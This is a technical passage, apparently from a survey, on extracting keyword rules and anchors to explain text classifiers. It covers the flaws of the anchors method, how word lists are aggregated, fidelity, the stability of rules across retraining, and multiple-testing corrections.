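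Later studies that included text were less encouraging. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested anchors and four other kinds of explanation on text and tabular data. They found clear evidence of a benefit in only two cases, neither involving anchors.

Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, asked 36 participants to predict whether a detector would label a text as human or machine-written. Those who saw anchors were right 69.4% of the time before seeing them and 69.9% afterwards. These anchors were weaker than the original ones. The standard search often took more than an hour per text, so Schoenegger and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.95 to 0.75 and limited the number of copies.

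People finding anchors useful doesn't show that anchors are faithful. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues tested the rules on real cases that the search hadn't used. Average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7% across three datasets and three classifiers, close to or above the 95% target. But with tables, the program alters a case by copying the columns not in the rule from another real row, so the altered cases look much like real ones. With text, it has to invent sentences, and Ribeiro and colleagues report no similar test on real texts.

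### How the altered texts affect the anchor

The paper describes a program that replaces words with others of the same part of speech, favouring those with similar meanings. Lopardo and colleagues found that the released code instead replaces words with the token "UNK", for "unknown", by default. As of February 2023, it had no option for using similar words, though a user could have the language model BERT fill in the words. Seldon, a software company, also made "UNK" the default in its widely available version of the method.

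Lopardo and colleagues proved that the default procedure is equivalent to tossing a coin for each word outside the anchor and replacing the word with "UNK" if the coin lands heads. A copy of the film sentence might be "UNK movie UNK not bad", which no reviewer would write. For the many classifiers that use only the counts of words they know, replacing a word with "UNK" is the same as deleting it.

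Coverage is almost meaningless under this procedure. A coin toss decides whether each word stays in a copy, so a word that occurs once in the text stays in about half of the copies, whether it is "the" or "mystification". Every one-word rule of this kind therefore has a coverage of about 50%, and every two-word rule about 25%. Choosing the rule with the widest coverage means choosing the shortest one, and Lopardo and colleagues also describe the default code this way.

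Seldon's *Anchor explanations for movie sentiment* shows how much the replacements can matter. Its classifier, a logistic regression on word counts, labels this sentence negative: "a visually flashy but narratively opaque and emotionally vapid exercise in style and mystification". Five ways of altering the text produced five different anchors.

| How the program replaces words | Anchor | Precision |
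|---|---|---|
| With "UNK" | flashy | 0.99 |
| With similar words | exercise, vapid | 0.99 |
| With similar words, strongly favouring the closest | exercise, flashy | 1.00 |
| With a language model, all words at once | exercise, flashy, opaque | 0.95 |
| With a language model, one word at a time | flashy, exercise, vapid | 0.96 |

All five meet the 0.95 threshold, each for its own set of altered texts. Some of the differences may be chance, because Seldon shows only one run of each. But the language model also led to longer anchors for a systematic reason: it can replace missing words with praise, whereas "UNK" adds nothing to the classifier's score. Some of the altered texts on which the fourth rule failed contained "enjoyable" and "imaginative", so the anchor needed more negative words to outweigh them. "Flashy" is enough for a negative prediction only if no favourable words replace the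 missing ones, which someone who saw only the first anchor might not realise.

The coin tosses can also remove an essential word from an anchor. Lopardo and colleagues give the example of a classifier that outputs "positive" only if a review contains both "very" and "good". For the review "Food is very good!" the anchor is "very" and "good", as it should be. Now suppose that a longer review contains "good" once and "very" several times. If the program keeps "good" fixed, the output changes only when "UNK" replaces every "very". With m occurrences, this happens with probability 2^−m, so the precision of "good" alone is:

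precision(good) = 1 − 2^−m

With four occurrences of "very", the precision of "good" alone is 1 − 2^−4 = 0.9375. This is below the 0.95 threshold, so the anchor still needs both words. A fifth "very" raises the precision to 1 − 2^−5 = 0.969, so "good" is enough by itself and "very" drops out of the anchor. Lopardo and colleagues ran the released code 100 times on each kind of review, and "very" disappeared from most of the anchors at the fifth occurrence.

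The resulting rule, "good → positive", is badly wrong about this classifier. Suppose that 1,000 real reviews contain "good" and 150 also contain "very". The classifier labels only those 150 positive, so the rule has a prediction precision of 15% on real reviews, compared with 96.9% on altered copies of the one review. The classifier also depends on "very", since deleting all five occurrences would flip the output. The rule omits "very" because the program removes each occurrence independently, with probability one half, and so rarely removes all five. If it removed them together, as LIME does, "good" would have a precision of only 50%, and "very" would stay in the anchor.

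The anchor could even be empty. If "very" and "good" each occur six times, a copy with no fixed words still contains both with probability (63/64)², or 0.969. The anchor is then empty only because the words occur so often, and both are still necessary for the prediction. According to Seldon's *Anchors*, however, an empty anchor indicates that no particular set of words is necessary.

### Irrelevant words and confident predictions

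The opposite error is an anchor that includes a word the classifier ignores. Lopardo and colleagues proved that this can't happen if the program tests every possible set of words, uses each set's exact precision, and returns the most precise of the shortest anchors. Fixing an ignored word doesn't affect the output, so removing it from a rule leaves a shorter rule with the same precision.

The proof doesn't apply to the released code, which searches only some of the sets, estimates their precision from samples, and may not return the most precise anchor. Lopardo and colleagues tested the code on a classifier that gave the word "indie" a weight of zero. Over 100 runs on one review, "indie" appeared in four of the ten most frequent anchors. They attribute this to the shortcuts in the search and note that other examples are easy to construct.

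Irrelevant words get into a rule most easily when the classifier is very confident. Suppose a review contains twelve words of praise and the classifier outputs "positive" as long as at least three remain. If the program keeps each of these words with probability one half, three or more survive in 98.1% of the copies. Any single word in the review, even "the", therefore passes the 0.95 precision threshold when kept fixed. A word of praise would have a slightly higher precision, 99.4%, so a search for the most precise rule would choose one of those. But the released code doesn't make this comparison, and Lopardo and colleagues found that for easy predictions it picks almost at random among many valid anchors.

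Lopardo and colleagues also have a more reassuring result for linear classifiers such as logistic regression, which add up one weight per word. They studied the common case in which the classifier multiplies each word's count by its inverse document frequency, a number that is higher for words found in fewer texts. Under a few technical conditions, and using an approximation that improves as texts get longer, they proved that the exhaustive search selects only words that support the prediction. It adds these words from highest to lowest weight times inverse document frequency until the precision is high enough. If "great" has a weight of 2 and an inverse document frequency of 3, and "superb" has a weight of 1.5 and an inverse document frequency of 6, the search adds "superb" first because its product is 9, compared with 6 for "great".

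To see how well the released code follows this order, they trained logistic regressions on three review collections and compared the anchors with the words that should come first. The table gives the average overlap, which is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in at least one. An overlap of 1 means the sets are identical.

| Reviews labelled positive | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB films |
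|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Classifier's probability below 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Classifier's probability below 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

When the classifier is less sure, fewer rules pass the threshold, and the anchors mostly contain the right words. Across all Yelp and IMDB reviews, the anchors match the right words poorly, even though these classifiers are among the simplest to explain. Anchors are therefore more trustworthy for predictions the classifier found hard than for obvious ones.

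Small neural networks behaved similarly. A network has no fixed weight for each word, so Lopardo and colleagues used the gradient for each word instead. The average overlap was between 0.45 and 0.76 over all reviews, and between 0.68 and 0.83 for those with a probability below 0.75. They repeated one of these tests on 50 restaurant reviews with BERT filling in the missing words, and found an overlap of 0.83. This suggests the result doesn't depend on "UNK". However, these networks also worked from word counts, whereas modern language models take word order into account, so the linear theory may describe modern models less well.

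Schoenegger and colleagues tested anchors on three transformer-based detectors. They explained each text five times and measured how well the five anchors agreed. Agreement averaged 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One of the detectors itself gives varying outputs, and the looser settings probably also made the search less stable. Even so, with a score this low, a single run is a poor basis for saying which words matter.

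They also joined random sentences from human-written and machine-written texts and checked where the anchor words came from. If a detector labels such a mixture "machine", the words responsible should mostly come from the machine-written sentences. 58.9% of anchor words came from the expected source, compared with 56.5% of randomly chosen words. The difference is statistically significant but very small.

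### Turning anchors into a word list

Each anchor explains one prediction, so a person would have to read many of them to understand a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest choosing a small set of anchors that together apply to as many cases as possible. In their rearrest data, a single anchor applied to about 5% of cases on average, while ten anchors chosen this way together applied to about half. They tried this only on tabular data. Word rules would probably apply to fewer cases, since most words occur in few texts.

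Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, instead rank single words by how often they serve as anchors. They take every text to which the classifier gives a certain label and test each word in it separately. The program keeps that one word, has a language model replace some of the others, and checks whether the label stays the same often enough. Write A⁺ for the number of times a word passes this test in texts with the label, and A⁻ for the number of times it fails. Mor and colleagues compare several ways to turn these counts into a score, including two from earlier work:

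square-root score = √A⁺

average score = A⁺ / (A⁺ + A⁻)

Suppose the texts labelled "negative" contain 100,000 words, of which 1,000 qualify as anchors. The invented counts below are for a very common word, a moderately common complaint word and a word that occurs once.

| | "the" | "broke" | "lopsided" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrences | 6,000 | 50 | 1 |
| Times it is an anchor (A⁺) | 60 | 40 | 1 |
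| Times it is not (A⁻) | 5,940 | 10 | 0 |
| Square-root score | 7.7 | 6.3 | 1.0 |
| Average score | 0.01 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The square-root score puts "the" first, although "the" passes the test only 1% of the time, the same rate as words in general. Taking the square root doesn't help, because it doesn't change the order of the words. The average score has the opposite problem, putting "lopsided" first based on a single occurrence, ahead of a word that passed 40 times out of 50.

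The same thing happened when Mor and colleagues trained a classifier on real data to tell genuine toy reviews from spam. For genuine reviews, the top ten words by square-root score included "it", "the", "to", "this" and "was". The average score produced words like "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths", which have no obvious connection with genuine reviews.

Mor and colleagues treat anchors such as "the" as noise. Some of them may come from sampling error, but confident predictions are probably another source. If nearly every altered copy of a text keeps its label, nearly every word in the text qualifies as an anchor. Common words occur in more of these texts, so they become false anchors more often, and sampling more copies wouldn't prevent this.

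Another earlier method lowers a word's square-root score if the word is an anchor for several labels. This penalty could help remove words such as "the", but Mor and colleagues found that most words were anchors for at most one label, so it changed little.

### Correcting for common words

Their own correction assumes that only a fraction α of the anchors are genuine. The words of genuine anchors follow one distribution, q, and the words of false anchors follow another, p. Words that fail the test also follow p. A word's expected share of all anchors is then a mixture of the two:

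share of anchors = α × q + (1 − α) × p

The word's share of all non-anchors provides an estimate of p. Solving for q gives the score:

q = (1/α) × share of anchors − (1/α − 1) × share of non-anchors

Mor and colleagues set α to 0.5, so the score is twice the word's share of the anchors minus its share of the non-anchors. Some scores are negative, and a smoothing step makes them all positive without changing their order.

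| | "the" | "broke" | "lopsided" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 1,000 anchors | 6% | 4% | 0.1% |
| Share of the 99,000 non-anchors | 6% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Corrected score before smoothing | 6% | 8% | 0.2% |

Now "broke" comes first and "lopsided" last, as they should. But "the" is still close behind "broke", and changing α can't fix this, because if a word has the same share of anchors as of non-anchors, the formula returns that share for any α. With α at 0.5, a word's score falls to zero only when the word passes the test about half as often as the average word. The correction therefore helps with common words but doesn't remove them. In the toy reviews, the corrected top ten words for genuine reviews were "not", "but", "disappointment", "broke", "small", "it", "would", "waste", "only" and "price". Removing common function words by hand produces a cleaner list, and Mor and colleagues do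 this in some experiments.

Single-word lists also lose the word combinations that made anchors attractive. The rule "not bad → positive" can't appear in such a list, because the program tests "not" and "bad" separately. If "not" ranks high on the list for genuine reviews, a reader can't tell whether the classifier responds to "not worth it", "does not work" or any use of "not".

### Testing the lists

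To compare the scores, Mor and colleagues removed the top word on each list from all texts with the label, then the top two, and so on up to twenty. After each removal they measured how far the classifier's probability for the label had dropped from its original value, then added up the drops and divided by the number of words removed plus one. If removing one word lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6, and removing a second lowers it to 0.5, the result for that text is (0.3 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.23. The final figure is the average over all texts with the label, including those that contain none of the words.

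The test used two collections of tweets and two of product reviews, with texts of at most 200 characters. The average score did worst, partly because the test's measure favours common words. Removing a rare word such as "tipping" has no effect on the thousands of reviews that don't contain it. The corrected score beat a simple baseline that ranks words by prediction precision, but precision is unreliable for rare words.

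The corrected score did only about as well as the square-root score, so the test offers little evidence that the correction finds words with more influence on the classifier. Mor and colleagues argue that the corrected score still produces more useful lists. For spam reviews of home and kitchen products, the square-root list included "and", "my" and "I", while the corrected list had "excellent", "wonderful" and "happy". The corrected list does look better, but the argument rests only on how plausible its words seem.

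The lists are slow to produce. Mor and colleagues needed almost two days to run the released anchor code on 10,000 texts, then improved the code and cut the time to just over an hour. They also made the anchor test less strict, for example by accepting lower confidence for each word. In most cases this didn't harm the lists, presumably because errors on single words partly cancel out over thousands of texts.

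Another shortcut lowers the precision threshold for words that have often been anchors in earlier texts. This makes it easier for a word with a high score to keep it, whether or not the score is warranted. This shortcut reduced the quality of the lists more than any other.

Mor and colleagues also tested some of the listed words more directly. They wrote short sentences that each contained a word from one label's list, and added each sentence to every text with a different label. Then they replaced or removed the listed word and repeated the test.

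| Added sentence | Drop in accuracy with the listed word | Drop without it |
|---|---|---|
| "It is just a small item." (alternative: "usual") | 60% | 8% |
| "People should support others more." (alternative: "back") | 62% | 1% |
| "I bought hand sanitizers." (alternative: no "hand") | 44% | 2% |

This large contrast is much better evidence of dependence than a high rank on a list. The word "hand" was at the top of the list for positive tweets about the coronavirus, apparently because people used it when writing about hand sanitizer. Adding it to other tweets changed many of the classifier's outputs, even though it expresses no opinion and a reader might have dismissed it as noise. Mor and colleagues report eight such sentences, which they wrote themselves for words they had picked from the lists, so the results don't show how many of the other words would pass the same test.

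## Agreement with the classifier's predictions

A rule list usually ends with a default label for texts that match none of its rules, so it labels every text. The list's fidelity is the share of texts that it labels the same way as the classifier.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Write f(x) for the label the classifier gives text x, and g(x) for the label the rule list gives it. Then:

fidelity = (number of texts with g(x) = f(x)) / (number of texts)

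As with accuracy, the texts should be held out, meaning that they played no part in finding the rules.

The formula for fidelity doesn't use the correct labels. Suppose a classifier is right on 90 of 100 held-out reviews. A rule list gives the same label as the classifier on 86 of those 90, and on 6 of the 10 that the classifier got wrong. Its fidelity is 92%. Its accuracy is 90%, because it is right on the 86 and on the 4 mistakes it doesn't copy. If it copied all 10 mistakes, its fidelity would rise to 96% and its accuracy would fall to 86%. We therefore can't infer a list's fidelity from accuracy figures such as Murdoch and Szlam's.

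### The cost of a short list

Suppose there are two labels and the default is "positive". We add a rule for "negative" that covers a share c of the texts, none of them covered by an earlier rule, with prediction precision p. The default agreed with the classifier on a share 1 − p of those texts, and the new rule agrees on a share p. The gain in fidelity is:

gain = c × (2p − 1)

If the classifier outputs "negative" for 30% of texts, the default alone has a fidelity of 70%. A rule that covers 2% of texts with 95% precision adds 1.8 percentage points, so ten such rules would raise fidelity to 88%. A phrase found in one text in a thousand adds only 0.09 points at the same precision, so it would take 200 rules of this kind to reach 88%.

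Ramon and colleagues measured fidelity on nine datasets. Two contain text. One has tweets about US airlines, which the classifier labels as positive or not, and the other has newsgroup posts, which it labels as being about atheism or not. The other seven datasets record behaviour, such as Facebook likes or supermarket purchases. The classifiers were logistic regressions. The rules came from decision trees, in which each path through a series of yes-or-no questions is one rule. Each path had at most five questions, so each tree had at most 32 rules.

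Ramon and colleagues compared rules about single words or items with rules about groups of them. An algorithm assigned each word to one group, and a group's value was the share of a text's words that belonged to it. In the table, the column for an empty list gives the share of the more common label in the data. This is roughly how often the default label alone would match the classifier's predictions, because Ramon and colleagues set each classifier to output "positive" about as often as that label occurs in the training data.

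| Fidelity (%) | Empty list (approximate) | Single words or items | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tweets | 83.9 | 90.5 | 90.8 |
| Newsgroup posts | 95.8 | 96.4 | 96.1 |
| Facebook likes | 67.6 | 75.1 | 81.7 |
| MovieLens films, small | 71.1 | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| MovieLens films, large | 71.7 | 75.5 | 78.9 |
| Yahoo films | 71.1 | 77.3 | 80.4 |
| Supermarket purchases | 54.8 | 68.7 | 69.4 |
| Dating profile ratings | 55.5 | 77.2 | 94.5 |
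| Flickr photos | 63.1 | 63.2 | 83.7 |

Groups raised fidelity by six points on average, but more than two thirds of the total gain came from the dating and Flickr data. On the two text datasets, groups changed fidelity by only 0.3 points, raising it on one and lowering it on the other. The study therefore gives little reason to replace keywords with groups when the classifier works on text.

Fidelity generally rose as Ramon and colleagues allowed more questions per path. It hardly changed for the newsgroup posts and the small MovieLens dataset, so a very short list of questions loses little fidelity there.

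### What the default label contributes

The classifier assigns only about 4% of newsgroup posts to atheism, so a list with no rules would reach a fidelity of about 95.8%. The extracted rules reach 96.4%, which removes only about 15% of the empty list's disagreements with the classifier. The rules for the airline tweets have a lower fidelity but remove about 41% of the disagreements that an empty list leaves.

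Ramon and colleagues also report an F-score for the positive label, treating the classifier's predictions as the correct labels. It is 64.0% for the airline rules, 32.7% for the newsgroup rules and 0.84% for the Flickr rules about single items. The last figure implies that the rules found about four of every 1,000 photos the classifier labelled positive. Almost all of the 63.2% fidelity of these Flickr rules comes from their default label.

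The F-score has the same weakness when most cases are positive. In the small MovieLens dataset, 71% of cases are positive, so a list that always outputs "positive" would have about 71% precision and 100% recall, for an F-score of about 83%. The extracted rules scored 82.0%. Comparing any score with that of an empty list is therefore safest.

In *CFIRE*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025) also check completeness. They count a rule set as complete only if it has at least one rule for every label and its precision is better than chance, so an empty list fails even if its fidelity is high.

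### Two words that occur together

Even a list with a fidelity of 100% may include words that the classifier does not use, as in the example of "manager" and "rude". Separating words that usually occur together can reveal this. Suppose a classifier of takeaway reviews outputs "negative" if a review contains "refund" and "positive" otherwise. Customers tend to write "requested a refund", so "requested" and "refund" nearly always occur together. In a sample of 1,000 held-out reviews, 50 contain both words and the rest contain neither.

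Two rule lists agree with the classifier on all 1,000 reviews. The first predicts "negative" if a review contains the word "refund" and "positive" otherwise. The second uses "requested" in place of "refund", although the classifier ignores "requested".

We write two versions of each of the 50 reviews, using different words in each. One version might say "I got a refund" and the other "I requested my money back".

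| | Classifier | "refund → negative" | "requested → negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 copies with only "refund" | negative | negative | positive |
| 50 copies with only "requested" | positive | positive | negative |
| Fidelity on the 100 copies | | 100% | 0% |

Collecting more reviews from the same source would be a slow way to find this out. The two lists give different labels only to texts that contain exactly one of the words, so their fidelities can't differ by more than the share of such texts. If that share is one in 1,000, the difference is at most 0.1 percentage points, and more than a third of samples of 1,000 reviews would contain no such text.

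### Whether the same rules return

When two words nearly always occur together, a rule learner can pick either one by chance, as in Sushil and colleagues' repeated runs. Ramon and colleagues tested for this by drawing ten random samples from the training data, extracting a tree from the classifier's outputs on each, and comparing the words or items in every pair of trees. Their stability score is the average overlap, calculated as in the anchor tests.

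Rules about single words had a stability of 33% on the airline tweets and 26% on the newsgroup posts. Two ten-word trees that share five words overlap by 33%. On the behavioural datasets, stability ranged from 6% to 38%. Rules about groups of words were less stable on both text datasets, at 18% and 16%, partly because the algorithm formed new groups for each sample. Larger trees also tended to be less stable, so the extra questions that raise fidelity can make the choice of words more arbitrary.

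Different explanation methods can pick out different words for the same classifier. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) applies LIME and anchors to classifiers so simple that the relevant words are known. One classifier checks for "good", or for "not" and "bad" together. For a review with all three words, the anchor is "good" alone, while LIME gives "good" the largest weight and "not" and "bad" smaller, equal ones. Another classifier gives "good" a weight of +5, "love" a weight of −1 and every other word zero. LIME reports both words, but the anchor contains only "good".

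Both answers are reasonable, because an anchor lists words that are enough for the prediction, while LIME lists words that contribute to it. Treating the anchor as a full list of the words the classifier uses would be a mistake.

Lopardo and Garreau also compared the words selected by LIME and anchors with the words that contributed most in logistic regressions, using the same three review collections as the earlier anchor tests. LIME's selections matched better and took less computing time. However, this comparison favours LIME because it fits a linear model and the classifiers were linear.

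### Retraining the classifier

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as its starting values and the order of the texts. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting values of their last layers. They used four transformer models and four datasets: financial headlines, film sentences, film reviews and biographies. The two classifiers in a pair gave the same label to 88–98% of test texts.

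Zafar and colleagues compared pairs of classifiers on texts for which both made the same prediction. For each classifier, they took the quarter of the tokens that an explanation method ranked highest. The average overlap ranged from 35% to 82% across four methods and all the pairs. Two randomly chosen quarters of the tokens would overlap by about 14%, so the rankings were more similar than chance would produce but far from identical.

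In one example, both classifiers labelled a sentence praising a "deftly wrought suspense yarn" as positive. The top tokens for the first classifier were "substance", "rather", "at", "yarn", "coloring" and "movie". For the second, they were "heart", "suspense", "at", "yarn" and the two pieces of "deftly". The lists share two of their ten distinct tokens, an overlap of 20%, and only the second includes the word of praise, "deftly". For another sentence, the overlap was 100%.

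Some of the overlap may not come from what the classifiers learned from their training texts. Zafar and colleagues also compared a trained classifier with one whose last layers still had random values. With the simplest gradient method, the average overlap was 69%, compared with 68% for two trained classifiers. All these models share the same pretrained lower layers, which could explain much of the similarity. SHAP, which hides tokens and measures how the output changes, distinguished the two cases much better, with an overlap of 29% when one classifier had random last layers and 65% when both were trained.

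Later work reduced the problem but did not remove it. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) repeated the test with four starting points and a method meant to make explanations more robust. Overlaps rose from 0.33–0.44 to 0.41–0.56, but three of the six pairs were still below 0.5. *More Than Words* (2021) ranked whole sentences instead of tokens, and these rankings were more stable across retraining in 8 of 12 comparisons. Sentence rankings are less useful for keyword rules, though, because they don't show which words matter.

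### When only one word is available

Zafar and colleagues suggest that redundancy in text is one cause of the instability. If a review praises a film in several ways, two classifiers can reach the same label through different words. If so, explanations should be more stable when only one word distinguishes the labels.

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, tested such a case. They wrote 10,000 sentences of ten words, half containing the name "John" and half "James", and trained 200 copies of a transformer to tell them apart. The copies differed only in their random choices. They then selected 100 equally accurate copies, explained their predictions by giving each word a relevance score, and measured how strongly each copy's scores correlated with the average of the others. The correlation was close to 1, and only the name received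 a high score. Shuffling the words of the sentences lowered the correlation slightly.

They then replaced "James" with a random word, so that the second class was defined only by the absence of "John". The copies could still learn the task perfectly, but the correlation for this class fell to about 0.7, because the method can only score words in the text and the decisive word is missing. Random scores would give a correlation of about 0. The correlation was higher here because the copies tended to agree on giving slightly more relevance to words at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word. None of these words determines the class, so the 0.7 is not evidence of a real keyword.

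A rule list can handle this case with its default label. The list "John → first class, otherwise second class" describes the task exactly. If the list needed a keyword for the second class, it would have to include an irrelevant word. A default can therefore be a real part of the description, though it can also inflate fidelity.

Loncour and colleagues also found that stability differed greatly between real tasks. Explanations were more stable for classifiers that sorted abstracts into astrophysics and mathematics than for ones that sorted French press articles into information and opinion. The researchers suggest this is because the abstracts have more distinctive vocabulary. But the press articles were also longer and in another language, and their classifiers started from a different pretrained model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of vocabulary.

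### Could the different rules all be correct?

A defender of rule extraction can reply that retrained classifiers differ, so their rules should too. If one copy of the takeaway classifier depends on "refund" and another on "requested", a faithful method would return a different rule for each.

Equally good models can make the same prediction for different reasons, which Müller and colleagues call the Rashomon effect. They therefore require a method to find rules of similar quality for every model, but not the same rules. They tested their method on 50 equally good models for each of 14 tasks with tabular data. They interpret steady precision and F-scores as a sign of robustness, and a varying number of rules as a sign that the method adapts to each model. But a noisy method could also produce rule sets of varying size, even for a single model.

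The reply is convincing for retraining, but it doesn't explain the other kinds of instability. Ramon and colleagues kept the classifier fixed and resampled only the texts used to extract the rules, yet the resulting trees overlapped by only 26% to 33% on text data. When Schoenegger and colleagues repeated anchor searches on the same text with the same detector, the results also barely agreed.

Researchers can separate the two sources of variation by repeating the extraction several times on each retrained classifier. If the rules vary as much within one classifier as between classifiers, the variation is no evidence that the classifiers differ. If the rules vary much more between classifiers, the classifiers probably differ, and researchers can confirm this by testing them on texts that contain one of the competing words without the other. In the takeaway example, the rule extracted from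 each copy should then predict that copy's outputs better than the other copy's rule does.

Even if all the differences are real, they limit how anyone can use the rules. A list extracted from one trained copy describes that copy, so a company that retrains its classifier needs to extract the rules again. Learning which words matter for the task in general requires rules that recur across many copies.

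### Conflicting and redundant rules

A single extracted rule set can also contain contradictory rules or redundant conditions. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) studies both problems in tabular data. Two rules conflict if they have different labels and some possible case satisfies both. For example, "delicious → positive" and "refund → negative" both apply to "The soup was delicious but I needed a refund for the rest".

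Siala and colleagues used a logic solver to check pairs of rules with different labels. About 50% of the pairs conflicted in rule sets learned with Orange, a widely used program, and 99% conflicted in those learned with Boomer, which combines the votes of many rules. Boomer's high figure is expected because its rules are meant to be added together, but it means that a reader can't infer the model's output from a single rule.

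Keyword rules are especially prone to conflict because any two words can appear in the same text. Every pair of rules with different labels therefore conflicts in principle, unless one of them requires a word to be absent. In practice, the effect depends on how often texts match conflicting rules and how the list resolves the conflict, for example by using the first match.

Siala and colleagues also repeated the tabular experiments of Ribeiro and colleagues, with three datasets and four classifiers for each. They found conflicting anchors for all 12 combinations, in 0.25% to 9.38% of the pairs with different labels. A classifier gives each case only one label, so at least one of the two anchors must be wrong wherever they conflict. People therefore can't combine anchors from different cases into a consistent set of rules without checking them against each other. These conflicts are compatible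 with the anchors' stated precision, which allows up to 5% of altered cases to change label and doesn't cover cases far from the original.

A condition is redundant if removing it leaves the rule set's behaviour unchanged. In a rule that requires both "worth" and "not worth the money", the first condition is redundant because the second implies it. A condition can also be redundant because of another rule. If one rule assigns "negative" to texts with "rude" and "waiter", and another assigns "negative" to texts with "rude" but without "waiter", then the presence of "waiter" makes no difference.

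Orange and Boomer produced almost no redundant conditions, but decision trees produced many. Siala and colleagues trained 196 classification trees with scikit-learn, which Ramon and colleagues also used. The analysis timed out for 21 of them. In 175 trees, other rules made some of the conditions redundant, 33% on average. Trees from a program that searches for an optimal tree had fewer redundant conditions, about 10% on average in the trees that had any.

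These percentages come from tabular data and may differ for text. But a redundant keyword is a problem in any rule list, because readers will assume the classifier uses it. Fidelity can't reveal this error, since the list gives the same outputs with or without the word.

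## Associations produced by chance or by data collection

Some keywords in a rule list have nothing to do with what the label means. In any finite collection, a few words will appear mostly with one label by chance. These patterns disappear in new texts from the same source. Dataset artefacts, such as a "read more" at the end of every positive review, also appear in the new texts because the same collection process adds them.

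### How many words match a label by luck

Suppose a collection has equal numbers of positive and negative texts, and 20,000 of its words carry no information about the label. If each of these words occurs in five texts, the probability that all five have the same label is 2 × (1/2)^5 = 1/16, so about 1,250 of the words will occur only in texts with one label by chance. Sorting the words by label precision will place these 1,250 ahead of a genuine complaint word with a precision of 95%.

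Requiring more occurrences helps, as the expected numbers for the same 20,000 words show.

| Texts containing each word | Words that match one label every time | Words that match one label at least 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,250 | 7,500 |
| 10 | 39 | 2,188 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 236 |
| 40 | almost 0 | 3.6 |

A minimum support of 20, which Zhang and colleagues used for film reviews, removes nearly all the perfect matches. But a researcher who accepts rules with 80% precision could still find more than 200 meaningless ones. The same arithmetic applies to a classifier's outputs if the classifier assigns each label equally often.

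### Correcting for the number of tests

A p-value is the probability of a match at least as strong as the observed one if the word and the label are unrelated. Researchers often accept a result when its p-value is below 0.05. This threshold is reasonable for one word chosen in advance, but not for a search through many words. Hämäläinen and Webb (2017), in *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery*, point out that if we test 100,000 meaningless patterns at this threshold, we can expect 5,000 to pass.

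The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20,000 words and an overall level of 0.01, each word needs a p-value below 0.0000005. The probability of one or more false rules is then at most 1%. A word that always appears with the same label needs 21 occurrences to pass, because (1/2)^20 is just above the threshold and (1/2)^21 is below it.

A word with fewer occurrences can't pass, whatever labels its texts have. Hämäläinen and Webb explain that such "untestable" patterns can't produce false discoveries, so we can leave them out of the count. If only 8,000 of the 20,000 words occur at least 20 times, we can divide by 8,000 instead. The threshold rises to 0.00000125, and a word with 20 perfect matches now passes.

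Bonferroni is strict because it guards against a single error in the whole list. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the expected share of errors among the accepted results. Their procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank i at which

p-value ≤ (i / number of tests) × target share of errors

It then accepts every result up to that rank. Suppose we test 20,000 words with a target of 5%, and 400 of them have p-values of 0.001 or less. At rank 400 the limit is 400/20,000 × 0.05 = 0.001, so all 400 pass. About 20 meaningless words, or 5% of the 400, would reach 0.001 by luck. Bonferroni at an overall level of 0.05 would accept only words with p-values below 0.0000025.

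Benjamini and Hochberg's example comes from a trial of two treatments for heart attacks, with 15 comparisons of patient outcomes. Three differences are significant under the Bonferroni correction, all concerning allergic reactions or bleeding. Under the new procedure, the difference in deaths is also significant, because its p-value of 0.0095 is below its limit of 4/15 × 0.05 = 0.013.

Hämäläinen and Webb prefer strict control when a false discovery would be intolerable, and control of the share of discoveries that are false for exploratory work. Rule extraction is usually exploratory, since researchers can test the surviving rules further. However, the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related in certain ways, and tests of keyword rules often aren't. For instance, evidence for "manager → negative" is evidence against "manager → positive". The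 Bonferroni correction doesn't need this assumption, and neither does a modified Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is about ten times stricter than the original for 20,000 words.

With either correction, the number of tests must include every pattern the search considered, not only those in the final list. That number is hard to determine for a program like Sushil and colleagues' rule learner, which abandons most of the combinations it tries.

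### New texts and shuffled labels

A simpler safeguard is to search for rules in one part of the data and test them in another. If each of the 1,250 perfectly matching words occurs in five new texts, the probability that all five have the predicted label is 1/32 for each word, so only about 39 words would match perfectly again.

We still need to correct for the number of rules we test on the new texts, but we test far fewer rules than the search considered. For example, 20,000 words form about 200 million pairs. With a Bonferroni correction for all of them at an overall level of 0.01, a pair must occur at least 35 times, always with the same label, to be significant. If we instead select 100 pairs in one half of the data and test only those in the other half, a pair needs only 14 occurrences in that second half, all with the label its rule predicts.

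But splitting the data leaves fewer examples in each half. Hämäläinen and Webb also warn that the result can depend on how we divide the data, and a rare pattern may end up entirely in one half. Ravuru and Srivastava combine the two safeguards, applying the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to one part of their data and repeating the test on another.

Testing a rule about a classifier's outputs requires no correct labels, so we can run the classifier on as many unlabelled texts as we can find. This makes chance errors in the extraction fairly easy to remove, at least for patterns that are not too rare.

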